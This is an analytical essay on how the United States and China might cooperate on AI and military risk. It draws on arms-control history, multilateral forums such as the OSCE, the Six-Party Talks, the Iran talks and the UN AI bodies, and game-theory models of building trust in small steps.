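Behavioural rules are therefore more promising where others can immediately see a breach and tell who committed it, as with ships at sea, than where the forbidden act happens inside a command post. In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a rule about behaviour, but a foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

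## How multilateral fora ease bilateral deadlocks, and when they do not

A rule about behaviour requires two rivals to reveal little, but they may still fail to agree on one because they have stopped meeting or because neither wants to be seen giving way. Gupta's version of the 2019 advice is to take such a dispute to a larger forum. This can help when the obstacle is pride or protocol, but it does not change what either government wants.

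### What a larger forum adds

Governments sometimes reject a text because of who wrote it. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked passers-by in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Ninety per cent thought the plan even-handed or favourable to the United States when interviewers attributed it to Ronald Reagan, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Although the study did not survey diplomats, they have to defend their texts to members of the public like these.

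A third party can avoid this reaction by writing the text itself, so that neither side has to accept the other's proposal. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators drafted an agreement between Egypt and Israel, asked each side only what was wrong with the draft, and revised it through about 23 versions in 13 days.

A government may also find it easier to make a concession to a group than to its rival. Suppose a rule on reporting accidents with uncrewed ships is worth 3 points to each of the two navies' governments. Domestic criticism would subtract 4 points if a government gave way to its rival, but only 1 if it joined thirty other states. Each government would refuse the rule in bilateral talks, where it would lose 1 point overall, and accept it in the group, where it would gain 2. If the rule itself left a government 2 points worse off, that government would refuse it in either forum.

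More parties also make more trades possible. One navy may want accident records that its rival holds, but the rival wants nothing the first navy can offer. If the rival wants access to a third country's port, and that country wants training from the first navy, the three can make a deal that no two of them could. This helps when specific reciprocity fails because one side has no matching concession to give.

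Multilateral bodies usually have their own calendar and staff, so they keep meeting when two of their members have fallen out. A government that has cut off bilateral talks as a punishment can attend without lifting the punishment. Its delegates can also talk privately to the rival's delegates there, without either government having to ask for a meeting or travel to the other's capital. American and Chinese presidents have often met this way on the sidelines of APEC and G20 summits. The larger forum then provides only the occasion, and any agreement is still bilateral.

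### Cyber measures before and after Crimea

The United States and Russia agreed on two sets of cyber measures in 2013, one between themselves and one in the 57-member Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 put both under the same strain.

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the bilateral measures in June 2013, alongside a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software. Officials could use the link between the two nuclear risk reduction centres, which operate around the clock, to ask about a suspicious incident. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. A working group would meet regularly to discuss threats.

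After Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended the presidential commission to which the working group belonged. The regular meetings stopped, but the communication lines stayed open. On 31 October 2016 the White House used the link between the two countries' nuclear centres to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

The OSCE adopted 11 voluntary measures in December 2013, including national contact points and consultations over incidents. Puscas mentions one in which states offered to share lists of their national terms and eventually produce a glossary by consensus. In March 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the members added five more, on subjects such as protecting communication channels, reporting software flaws and securing critical infrastructure. An American ambassador chaired the working group, and Russia joined the consensus.

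This is good evidence that a standing body can keep rivals talking after they have cut direct contact, but poor evidence that the talks restrained anyone. In December 2015, less than three months before the OSCE agreed to cooperate on protecting critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In a statement attached to the 2013 decision, Russia had also stressed its sovereign right to govern the internet at home. The measures were voluntary, so Moscow could support them without changing its conduct.

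The comparison is also not quite fair, because the bilateral measures were more demanding. A secure line between two named officials requires more political will than an invitation to share views. If Washington and Moscow had agreed in 2013 only to exchange lists of terms, that exchange might have survived Russia's annexation of Crimea too.

### The Six-Party Talks

In the dispute over North Korea's nuclear weapons, the United States and North Korea disagreed about the format of the talks. Their 1994 bilateral deal had collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea wanted to negotiate with the United States alone again, but George W. Bush's administration refused, partly because it wanted China and others to share responsibility for holding North Korea to its promises. China broke the deadlock by hosting six-country talks, which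 also included South Korea, Japan and Russia, from August 2003. This format allowed the United States to say that it was not negotiating bilaterally, while North Korean diplomats could still speak to Americans in the same building.

China also wrote the text that the six adopted on 19 September 2005. Its diplomats circulated successive drafts and finally pressed the others to accept one or take the blame for failure. North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, the others offered energy and assurances about its security, and all agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action". They could not agree whether North Korea would receive a civilian reactor before or after it disarmed, so they committed only to discuss the reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it had the reactor.

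The talks then stalled over frozen North Korean funds. Just before the joint statement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the bank froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The next breakthrough came in January 2007, when the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, met his North Korean counterpart in Berlin without the other four parties. The six governments turned the results into an agreement the following month.

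The other parties were useful at this stage because they had things to trade. North Korea would receive 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil for shutting down its reactor at Yongbyon, and the equivalent of up to a million tonnes in total as it disabled its facilities. The other five parties would share the cost. When commercial banks refused to handle the frozen money, a Russian bank accepted it. North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007. Japan's presence had added another source of aid to the talks, but it also added another dispute, and Japan withheld its share of the fuel because North Korea had not resolved its past abductions of Japanese citizens.

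The last round, in December 2008, failed because North Korea would not accept written verification rules that let inspectors take samples. North Korea left the talks in April 2009. China could word a text to get around a disagreement about timing, but samples from a nuclear site could reveal past activity, and no wording could satisfy a government that wanted to keep that activity secret. North Korea may never have meant to give up its weapons, so we cannot tell from the talks whether a better process would have succeeded.

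### Iran and the secret channel in Oman

The negotiations with Iran reversed the order Gupta recommends. Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States had negotiated with Iran in a multilateral forum since 2006, but the talks had stalled. Americans and Iranians, whose governments had not had diplomatic relations since 1980, could say little of substance to each other in front of so many others.

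Oman offered a private setting, where two American officials held an exploratory meeting with Iranians in July 2012. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger delegation there in March 2013. The meetings became more productive after Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president that August, and by the autumn the two sides had drafted much of an interim agreement. The Americans told their European partners about the channel only then. When the full group met in Geneva in early November, France publicly objected that the draft was too lenient, especially on a reactor that could produce plutonium. The group agreed on revised terms on 24 November 2013.

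Iran still could not get most of what it was bargaining for through the secret channel alone, because the United States could not lift European or UN sanctions by itself. The larger forum included the other governments Iran needed. It also let Rouhani present the result at home as an agreement with the world's major powers rather than a surrender to Washington. The negotiators had a full agreement by July 2015.

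Russia's part in the Iran nuclear talks shows better than the OSCE's list of cyber measures how multilateral work can continue despite a bilateral dispute. The United States and Russia imposed sanctions on each other over Ukraine in 2014 but kept negotiating jointly with Iran. In December 2015 Russia shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of Iran under the agreement. Both governments wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, and both could measure how much uranium left the country.

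The negotiators also designed the deal so that Russia or China could not use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect Iran from sanctions if it cheated, as they ordinarily could have. A complaint by any party started a 30-day period, after which the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, but none could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

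The group had no comparable leverage over its strongest member, the United States, which left the agreement in May 2018 against the wishes of all the others and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

In both nuclear cases, two governments settled the hardest points in private, and the larger group funded the deal, ratified it or gave it political cover. This supports using a multilateral forum alongside a bilateral channel, but not replacing the bilateral channel with a larger forum, which Gupta's wording suggests.

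### What Washington and Beijing have signed on AI

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain persuaded the United States, China, 25 other countries and the European Union to sign a declaration that the most advanced AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had called the meeting and overseen the drafting, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to endorse the other's text.

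The UN General Assembly let the two governments go further in 2024. In March the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July China led one on helping poorer countries build their own capacity in AI, and the United States co-sponsored it. The official bilateral talks that Hass called shambolic took place in Geneva in May, between the two resolutions. The two governments thus exchanged equal and public steps at a time when their officials could not agree on an agenda.

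This is the best evidence in the AI record for the claim that a larger forum helps, but the states gave up little at each step. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military uses. The United States and Russia made a similar gesture on cybersecurity in late 2021, when they jointly sponsored a General Assembly resolution on responsible behaviour by states. Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months after the Assembly adopted it.

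| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
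| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN vote on the scientific panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
| Founding agreement of China's AI organisation, July 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |

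All five texts that both governments supported are voluntary and general. Neither accepted a specific limit on its own systems in any of them.

### The military AI summits

At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, support rose and then fell as the texts became more specific. More than 50 countries endorsed a short "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, put the total at 40 when it compared the three summits later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) grew to 45.

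The principles were modest. States would affirm human responsibility for AI weapons, keep clear chains of command, test their systems, and share information about national oversight where this was "consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some governments were still uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries wary of joint commitments. A quarrel among allies could therefore weaken a text about weapons even though the quarrel was not under discussion.

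The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did. If he is right, a summit declaration does little, because it provides no way to detect or punish a breach. If the governments are in an assurance game instead, a declaration that many militaries sign could make each more confident that the others will test their weapons properly. But confidence about the United States, China and Russia matters most. RSIS doubts there will be another summit and thinks any successor will have to do more than produce documents.

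### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Two newer UN bodies separate scientific assessment of AI from bargaining. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. A scientific panel of 40 people assesses evidence about AI, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The Assembly excluded military uses from the Dialogue, so the Dialogue cannot take up most of the dangers that concerned Imbrie and Kania.

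The United States was dissatisfied despite the consensus. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The following February, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and that her government would not cede authority to bodies open to authoritarian influence. She promised support for "like-minded nations" instead. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. Ukraine abstained because one of the members was Russian.

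A panel like this suits a deadlock over facts. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether a certain kind of system can copy itself, scientists whom neither government controls might settle the question, or at least show where evidence is lacking. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the panel the task of moving officials "from competing claims to shared facts" (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel includes two American and two Chinese members.

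The UN scientific panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its central difficulty is that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's leaders deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This probably makes it easier for American and Chinese experts to stay on the panel, but it leaves governments to argue about what to do, which is where the two countries differ most.

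The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states had a seat, and the United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior official. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments gave priority to capacity-building and most other groups to safety. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) calls the agreement voiced at the meeting superficial because the participants did not share an idea of what governing AI was for. At a later Brookings event, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants valued the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the subject, though others found its discussions abstract.

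By November 2026 the UN had scheduled the second session for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The General Assembly had not yet authorised a third, although the panel's members serve for three years. The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the session. According to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, they must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will go to a UN review in September 2027. This gives the chairs a text to draft and a deadline, neither of which the Geneva session had.

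### China's organisation and the American alternative

China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, its vice foreign minister called for rules made by international consensus and attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American export controls. CSIS argues that China favours making rules in large bodies because this would dilute American influence and because supporting it wins China goodwill in developing countries. China's preference could still be sincere, but these motives give Washington a reason to discount it.

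Beijing has also built its own forums. The Next Web (2026) says it conducts AI diplomacy through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, neither of which includes the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

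The World AI Cooperation Organization may well help its members obtain technology and training, but it offers nothing yet to help resolve a deadlock with the United States, which did not join. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the body will uphold the UN Charter and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping called it an answer to the developing world, and Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Neither article describes a procedure for handling an accident or a complaint between members.

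Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after a June 2026 summit. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described this sort of behaviour in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). States that dislike an existing institution may move an issue to another one or create a competitor, and the competition can undermine the original institution's rules.

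On AI, having more issues to trade has made agreement between China and America harder. China offers developing countries training and technology, and America offers them access to its chips and models, so each bargains with third countries for support rather than with the other for restraint. Some countries accept both offers. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and China's organisation in July. Such a country could in principle carry messages or draft a text that both sides would accept, as Oman and China did in the nuclear talks, though Kazakhstan has not publicly offered to do so.

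### Numbers, vetoes and absent powers

Axelrod and Keohane listed the number of players among the conditions for cooperation because reciprocity gets harder to enforce as a group grows. In a pair, the victim of a breach knows whom to punish, but in a group, a government that abandons the common rule in response to one member's breach also hurts the members that have kept it. It may also prefer to leave retaliation to others.

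Honest mistakes also make reciprocity harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally breaking a rule in any year, and that accidents are independent. The chance of at least one breach a year is about 4 per cent with two members, 11 per cent with six, and 68 per cent with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 0.68). Two members could suspend the rule after every breach and still keep it in force most of the time. An organisation the size of the OSCE could not, which helps to explain why large bodies tend to adopt voluntary measures. If they do punish breaches, they have to target a single member, as the Iran agreement did.

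The same arithmetic applies to decisions by consensus. If each of 57 states independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a draft, it passes only 32 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, the drafters would have to cut each state's chance of objecting to less than 1 in 500. In practice, states follow allies and regional groups, so the odds are better, but drafters still remove whatever might offend anyone. CSIS uses the phrase "minimum common denominator" for the resolution that set up the Global Dialogue.

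A single government can also use the consensus rule to block what others want. In 2023 Russia refused to let Estonia chair the OSCE, and Malta took the post instead. The General Assembly can avoid such blocking by voting, as it did over the scientific panel. That vote produced a large majority, but it did not include the country that leads in AI.

That absence matters more than the size of the majority. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If both accepted a limit on training very large models, it would cover most of this computing power even if no other state signed, whereas a treaty among all the others would cover about a tenth. Smaller states still have a strong claim to be heard, because accidents and attacks will affect them too.

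Companies also own many of the systems. Edelman, in the conversation published by Brookings, points out that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society do not take part, which suits AI less well than it suited nuclear weapons. Companies have sometimes been more willing to attend than their government. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the UN's launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, but the United States was absent. Companies may improve a discussion of testing, but they cannot promise restraint on behalf of the Pentagon.

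Large bodies are also slow. The panel reports that the software tasks AI agents can complete have been doubling in size every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will be able to handle tasks roughly three to six times as large by the Global Dialogue's second session, ten months after its first. Edelman doubts that international organisations can keep up when national governments cannot, and he expects talks between Washington and Beijing to continue to lead the global effort. He took part in a UN expert group on cybersecurity and describes a more modest use for such bodies, in which experts work out common understandings and governments then adopt the ones they like, or none.

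For AI, third-party drafting is most promising where the two governments already want the same thing but disagree over wording or who gets credit. For example, a neutral group could define a "serious incident", and Washington and Beijing could use that definition in a bilateral arrangement without either having to accept the other's wording. Beijing may not regard South Korea as neutral because it is an American ally, so its pairing with Saint Kitts and Nevis is useful. Drafting would help much less in a dispute over inspecting data centres, because new wording cannot resolve a disagreement over substance, just as Chinese drafting could not get inspectors their samples from North Korea.

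The current dispute over the forum is even harder to resolve. China wants the UN to have the central role and the United States opposes this, so moving the dispute to the UN would concede China's point before the talks began. The Six-Party Talks got past a similar dispute because each side could describe the same meetings in its own way. Washington and Beijing could do the same by negotiating directly and reporting the results to the UN. China could then call the arrangement part of a global process, and the United States could call it a bilateral deal.

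## Starting with small issues and the case histories

The 2019 advice was for two rivals to begin with a small, tractable issue, whichever forum they use. A small exchange might show whether the other side keeps its word, and it might leave both governments with people and procedures they can use on a harder problem. The United States and the Soviet Union went from a teleprinter line to treaties with inspectors, but several American agreements with China have stayed about as small as they began.

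### A trial at low stakes

Suppose one of the two navies is considering an exchange of records of accidents with uncrewed ships. Its analysts put the probability that the rival is trustworthy at 0.6. If the rival cooperates, the navy gains the stake, meaning the value of what it has put into the exchange. If the rival betrays it, by sending false records and searching the genuine ones for weaknesses, the navy loses twice the stake. Exchanging everything at once, at a stake of 10, is worth

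0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so the navy should refuse.

The navy could instead begin by exchanging records of minor harbour collisions, at a stake of 1. This trial loses a little on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. But if the trial exposes every untrustworthy rival, the navy will go on to the full exchange only with a trustworthy one, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 and makes the whole plan worth 5.8 on average.

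The small trial loses points on average, so the navy benefits only through what it learns. If untrustworthy rivals send honest records in the trial and wait to cheat until the full exchange, the navy learns nothing. It gains 1 point from the trial, still puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.6, and loses 2 points on average if it then exchanges everything.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models the relationship between a manager and a new worker. In each period the manager decides how important a project to assign, and the worker cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship, and only the worker knows how much he would gain from it. The model extends two articles by Joel Watson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, which showed that partners who would cooperate if they knew each other's motives can always reach lasting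 cooperation by starting small, however suspicious they are at first. But the stakes have to rise slowly, because a worker inclined to betray will behave well until he gets an important project if he expects one soon.

A simplified version of the game shows how slowly the stakes must rise for an untrustworthy partner to betray early. Suppose the partner gains the stake in every round in which it cooperates and 4 times the stake if it betrays, which it can do only once. Let w again be the weight it gives to the next round. Betraying now, at stake s, brings 4s, while waiting one round and betraying at the next stake, s′, brings s + 4ws′. The partner will betray now only if s′ is no more than 3s/(4w). If w is 0.5, each stake can be up to 1.5 times the last, and going from 1 to 10 takes six increases. If w is 0.7, the stakes can grow by only about 7 per cent a round, and going from 1 to 10 takes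 34 increases. If w is 0.75 or above, the partner would rather keep cooperating indefinitely. The jump from 1 to 10 in the navy's plan would therefore expose only a very impatient rival, and 5.8 is the best case.

The parties also have to keep to the schedule. After a good first round, two honest partners would both like to skip to the full exchange, and a betrayer who foresees this will wait until then to cheat. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best arrangements expose untrustworthy partners quickly, unlike in his earlier result for partners who can renegotiate as they go. Governments are poorly placed to keep to a slow schedule because leaders usually want to follow a successful summit with a larger announcement at the next one.

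Laboratory experiments give qualified support to starting small. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. In theory the second round should have larger stakes, "but not too much larger". Hua and Watson report that players did use small starts to achieve cooperation.

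Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested whether people do better when they can build trust in small steps than when they must choose between high trust and none. In their baseline game, a sender who does not trust the receiver keeps 24 points. Low trust earns the sender 32 points if the receiver reciprocates and 20 if not, while high trust earns 56 or nothing. They compared four such games with versions that offered only high trust or none. Small steps raised the players' joint earnings in only one of the four, where some receivers were computers programmed never to reciprocate and the sender had relatively little to gain from trusting. In the other three, most senders were willing to trust fully at once, so testing the receiver first either made no difference to joint earnings or reduced them. Hostile governments are probably closer to the game where small steps helped,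 which favours starting small. But a sender in the laboratory finds out immediately whether the receiver has cheated, while a government may not find out for years.

A trial can reveal more about competence than about intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson 1999) examines firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer country to learn whether it could fill a large one. A supplier can hide a plan to cheat by behaving well until the large order arrives, but it can't hide an inability to meet deadlines this way. Similarly, a small exchange may show a navy that its rival's safety office loses messages or cannot get accident records from its own fleet.

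### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Both governments had proposed faster communications between leaders earlier that year, but the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. In December an American working paper listed measures against accidental war that the two countries could adopt together or one at a time. The two governments set up the hotline with a *Memorandum of Understanding* on 20 June 1963.

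The Washington–Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed its own alphabet. Neither side had to disclose anything about its weapons or promise to answer. The United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the two countries had modernised it three times by 1988. Kennedy (1963), *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the link "a limited but practical step forward" and expressed hope that "more encompassing measures" would follow.

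The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, followed within seven weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958 but were deadlocked over inspections. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections when the United States wanted 20. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets would still discuss only two or three. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the deadlock ended after Khrushchev proposed on 2 July to leave out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections. He had rejected a similar Western proposal in September 1961. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

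*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) presents these events as a success for Osgood's graduated steps. On 10 June Kennedy had said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not test there either. In the months after the treaty, each side announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear weapons material, and withdrew a modest number of troops from the front lines in central Europe. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Larger agreements came later: the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the SALT I limits on missiles in 1972.

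The dates do not support the idea that small agreements led step by step to larger ones. The test-ban talks had been going on for five years when the two governments signed the hotline agreement, and Kennedy had announced the Moscow meeting ten days earlier. The hotline therefore cannot have started the negotiation, and it probably did little to finish it. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger over fallout explain both agreements better. The link from the test ban to the later treaties is more plausible, and U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) calls the ban a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the arms race accelerated between the test ban and those treaties. The Soviet Union had about a hundred intercontinental missiles in 1963 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Moscow was more willing to discuss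 limits on missiles once it had nearly caught up with the United States.

### Moscow in May 1972

At their summit in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements of very different sizes on three successive days. On 24 May Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to cooperate in space and to link an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit. On 25 May representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. On 26 May Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, which limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. This timing suggests that small agreements don't have to build trust for years before a large one can be signed.

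An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 in the successful Apollo–Soyuz mission. Their cabins were incompatible because the American one held pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure and the Soviet one held ordinary air, so the Americans built an airlock to go between them. Engineers from both countries also designed a docking ring that worked the same way on either craft, so neither had to be the passive one in docking. To do all this, the two sides had to tell each other in detail how their spacecraft worked.

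The two governments then planned to link the American space shuttle with a Soviet space station. They dropped the idea as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in 1982 in protest at martial law in Poland. A shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir in 1995, using a mechanism descended from the 1975 design. The engineering was still useful after twenty years, but the goodwill from the mission had not prevented the break in cooperation, and work resumed only after the Soviet Union dissolved.

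The naval agreement had a better record. Soviet and American ships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 Soviet warships bumped the destroyer USS Walker on two successive days. The 1972 agreement barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. It also required three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. It set no fixed minimum distances between ships, which the Soviets wanted but the Americans refused, and it did not cover submerged submarines.

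Officers from the two navies met each year to review that year's incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Soviet Union later signed similar agreements with Britain and other NATO members, and in 1989 it agreed with the United States on rules for dangerous encounters on land and in the air. The meetings never led to limits on the size of either navy, which the United States opposed throughout, so the arrangement failed by the sequencing claim's standard. It still worked as a way of preventing collisions for nearly two decades of the Cold War, which is a reason to choose first steps that are worth having even if no further agreement follows.

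### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The European talks come closest to a progression from small commitments to larger ones on a single subject. On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, under which they would voluntarily announce large military exercises so that nobody would mistake one for an invasion. Eleven years later, the same 35 states made the announcements mandatory and the exercises subject to inspection.

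| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Exercises to announce | Above 25,000 troops | At or above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | Hosts may invite them | Hosts must invite them at or above 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each state |

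The Soviet Union complied with the first set of rules grudgingly. In September 1981 it held Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, during the crisis over the Solidarity trade union in neighbouring Poland. It announced the exercise but omitted the number of troops, and the United States accused it of breaking the Final Act. A review conference in Belgrade had already ended in 1978 without new measures. An observer in 1981 could reasonably have judged the Helsinki notices a failure.

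The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 and made little progress on inspections until Gorbachev, who had taken office in March 1985, changed the Soviet position. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm and accepted inspections on Soviet soil. A state that received an inspection request had to let inspectors in within 36 hours. American officers made the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987. That December the two superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which provided for much more intrusive inspections. A treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe followed in 1990, and START in 1991.

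Gorbachev was the main cause, since his predecessors had not accepted a single inspector in nearly ten years of voluntary notices. But the earlier work probably made the change faster. By 1986 the negotiators already had a forum, a definition of a notifiable exercise, and years of argument over thresholds, so they could adjust the numbers instead of starting from nothing. On this reading, the small steps helped the negotiators have an agreement ready for Gorbachev to sign eighteen months after he came to power, but did not cause the political change behind it.

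### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1988 experiment is more clearly connected to what followed, because it addressed the point holding up an existing treaty. As the Office of the Historian's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963* notes, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismometers could tell a 150-kiloton explosion from a larger one. They wanted to run a cable into the ground beside the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurement, which did not require foreigners at the test site.

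Each country therefore let the other measure one of its explosions by both methods, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed both methods, with the cable method allowed for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. Weapons scientists who had met through the experiment later worked together on securing nuclear material in post-Soviet Russia.

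The experiment still needed the political opening that Gorbachev provided. It also came late, since the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the treaty took effect. But the negotiators could point to a specific disagreement that the experiment had helped settle, which nobody can do for the hotline or Apollo–Soyuz.

### American and Chinese steps that did not grow

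In October 1994 an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent fighters towards the American aircraft. The two defence ministries then negotiated the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to prevent accidents at sea, and signed it in January 1998. It had a similar purpose to the 1972 agreement but contained far less. It provided for an annual meeting and working groups on maritime safety, but set no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave when they encountered each other.

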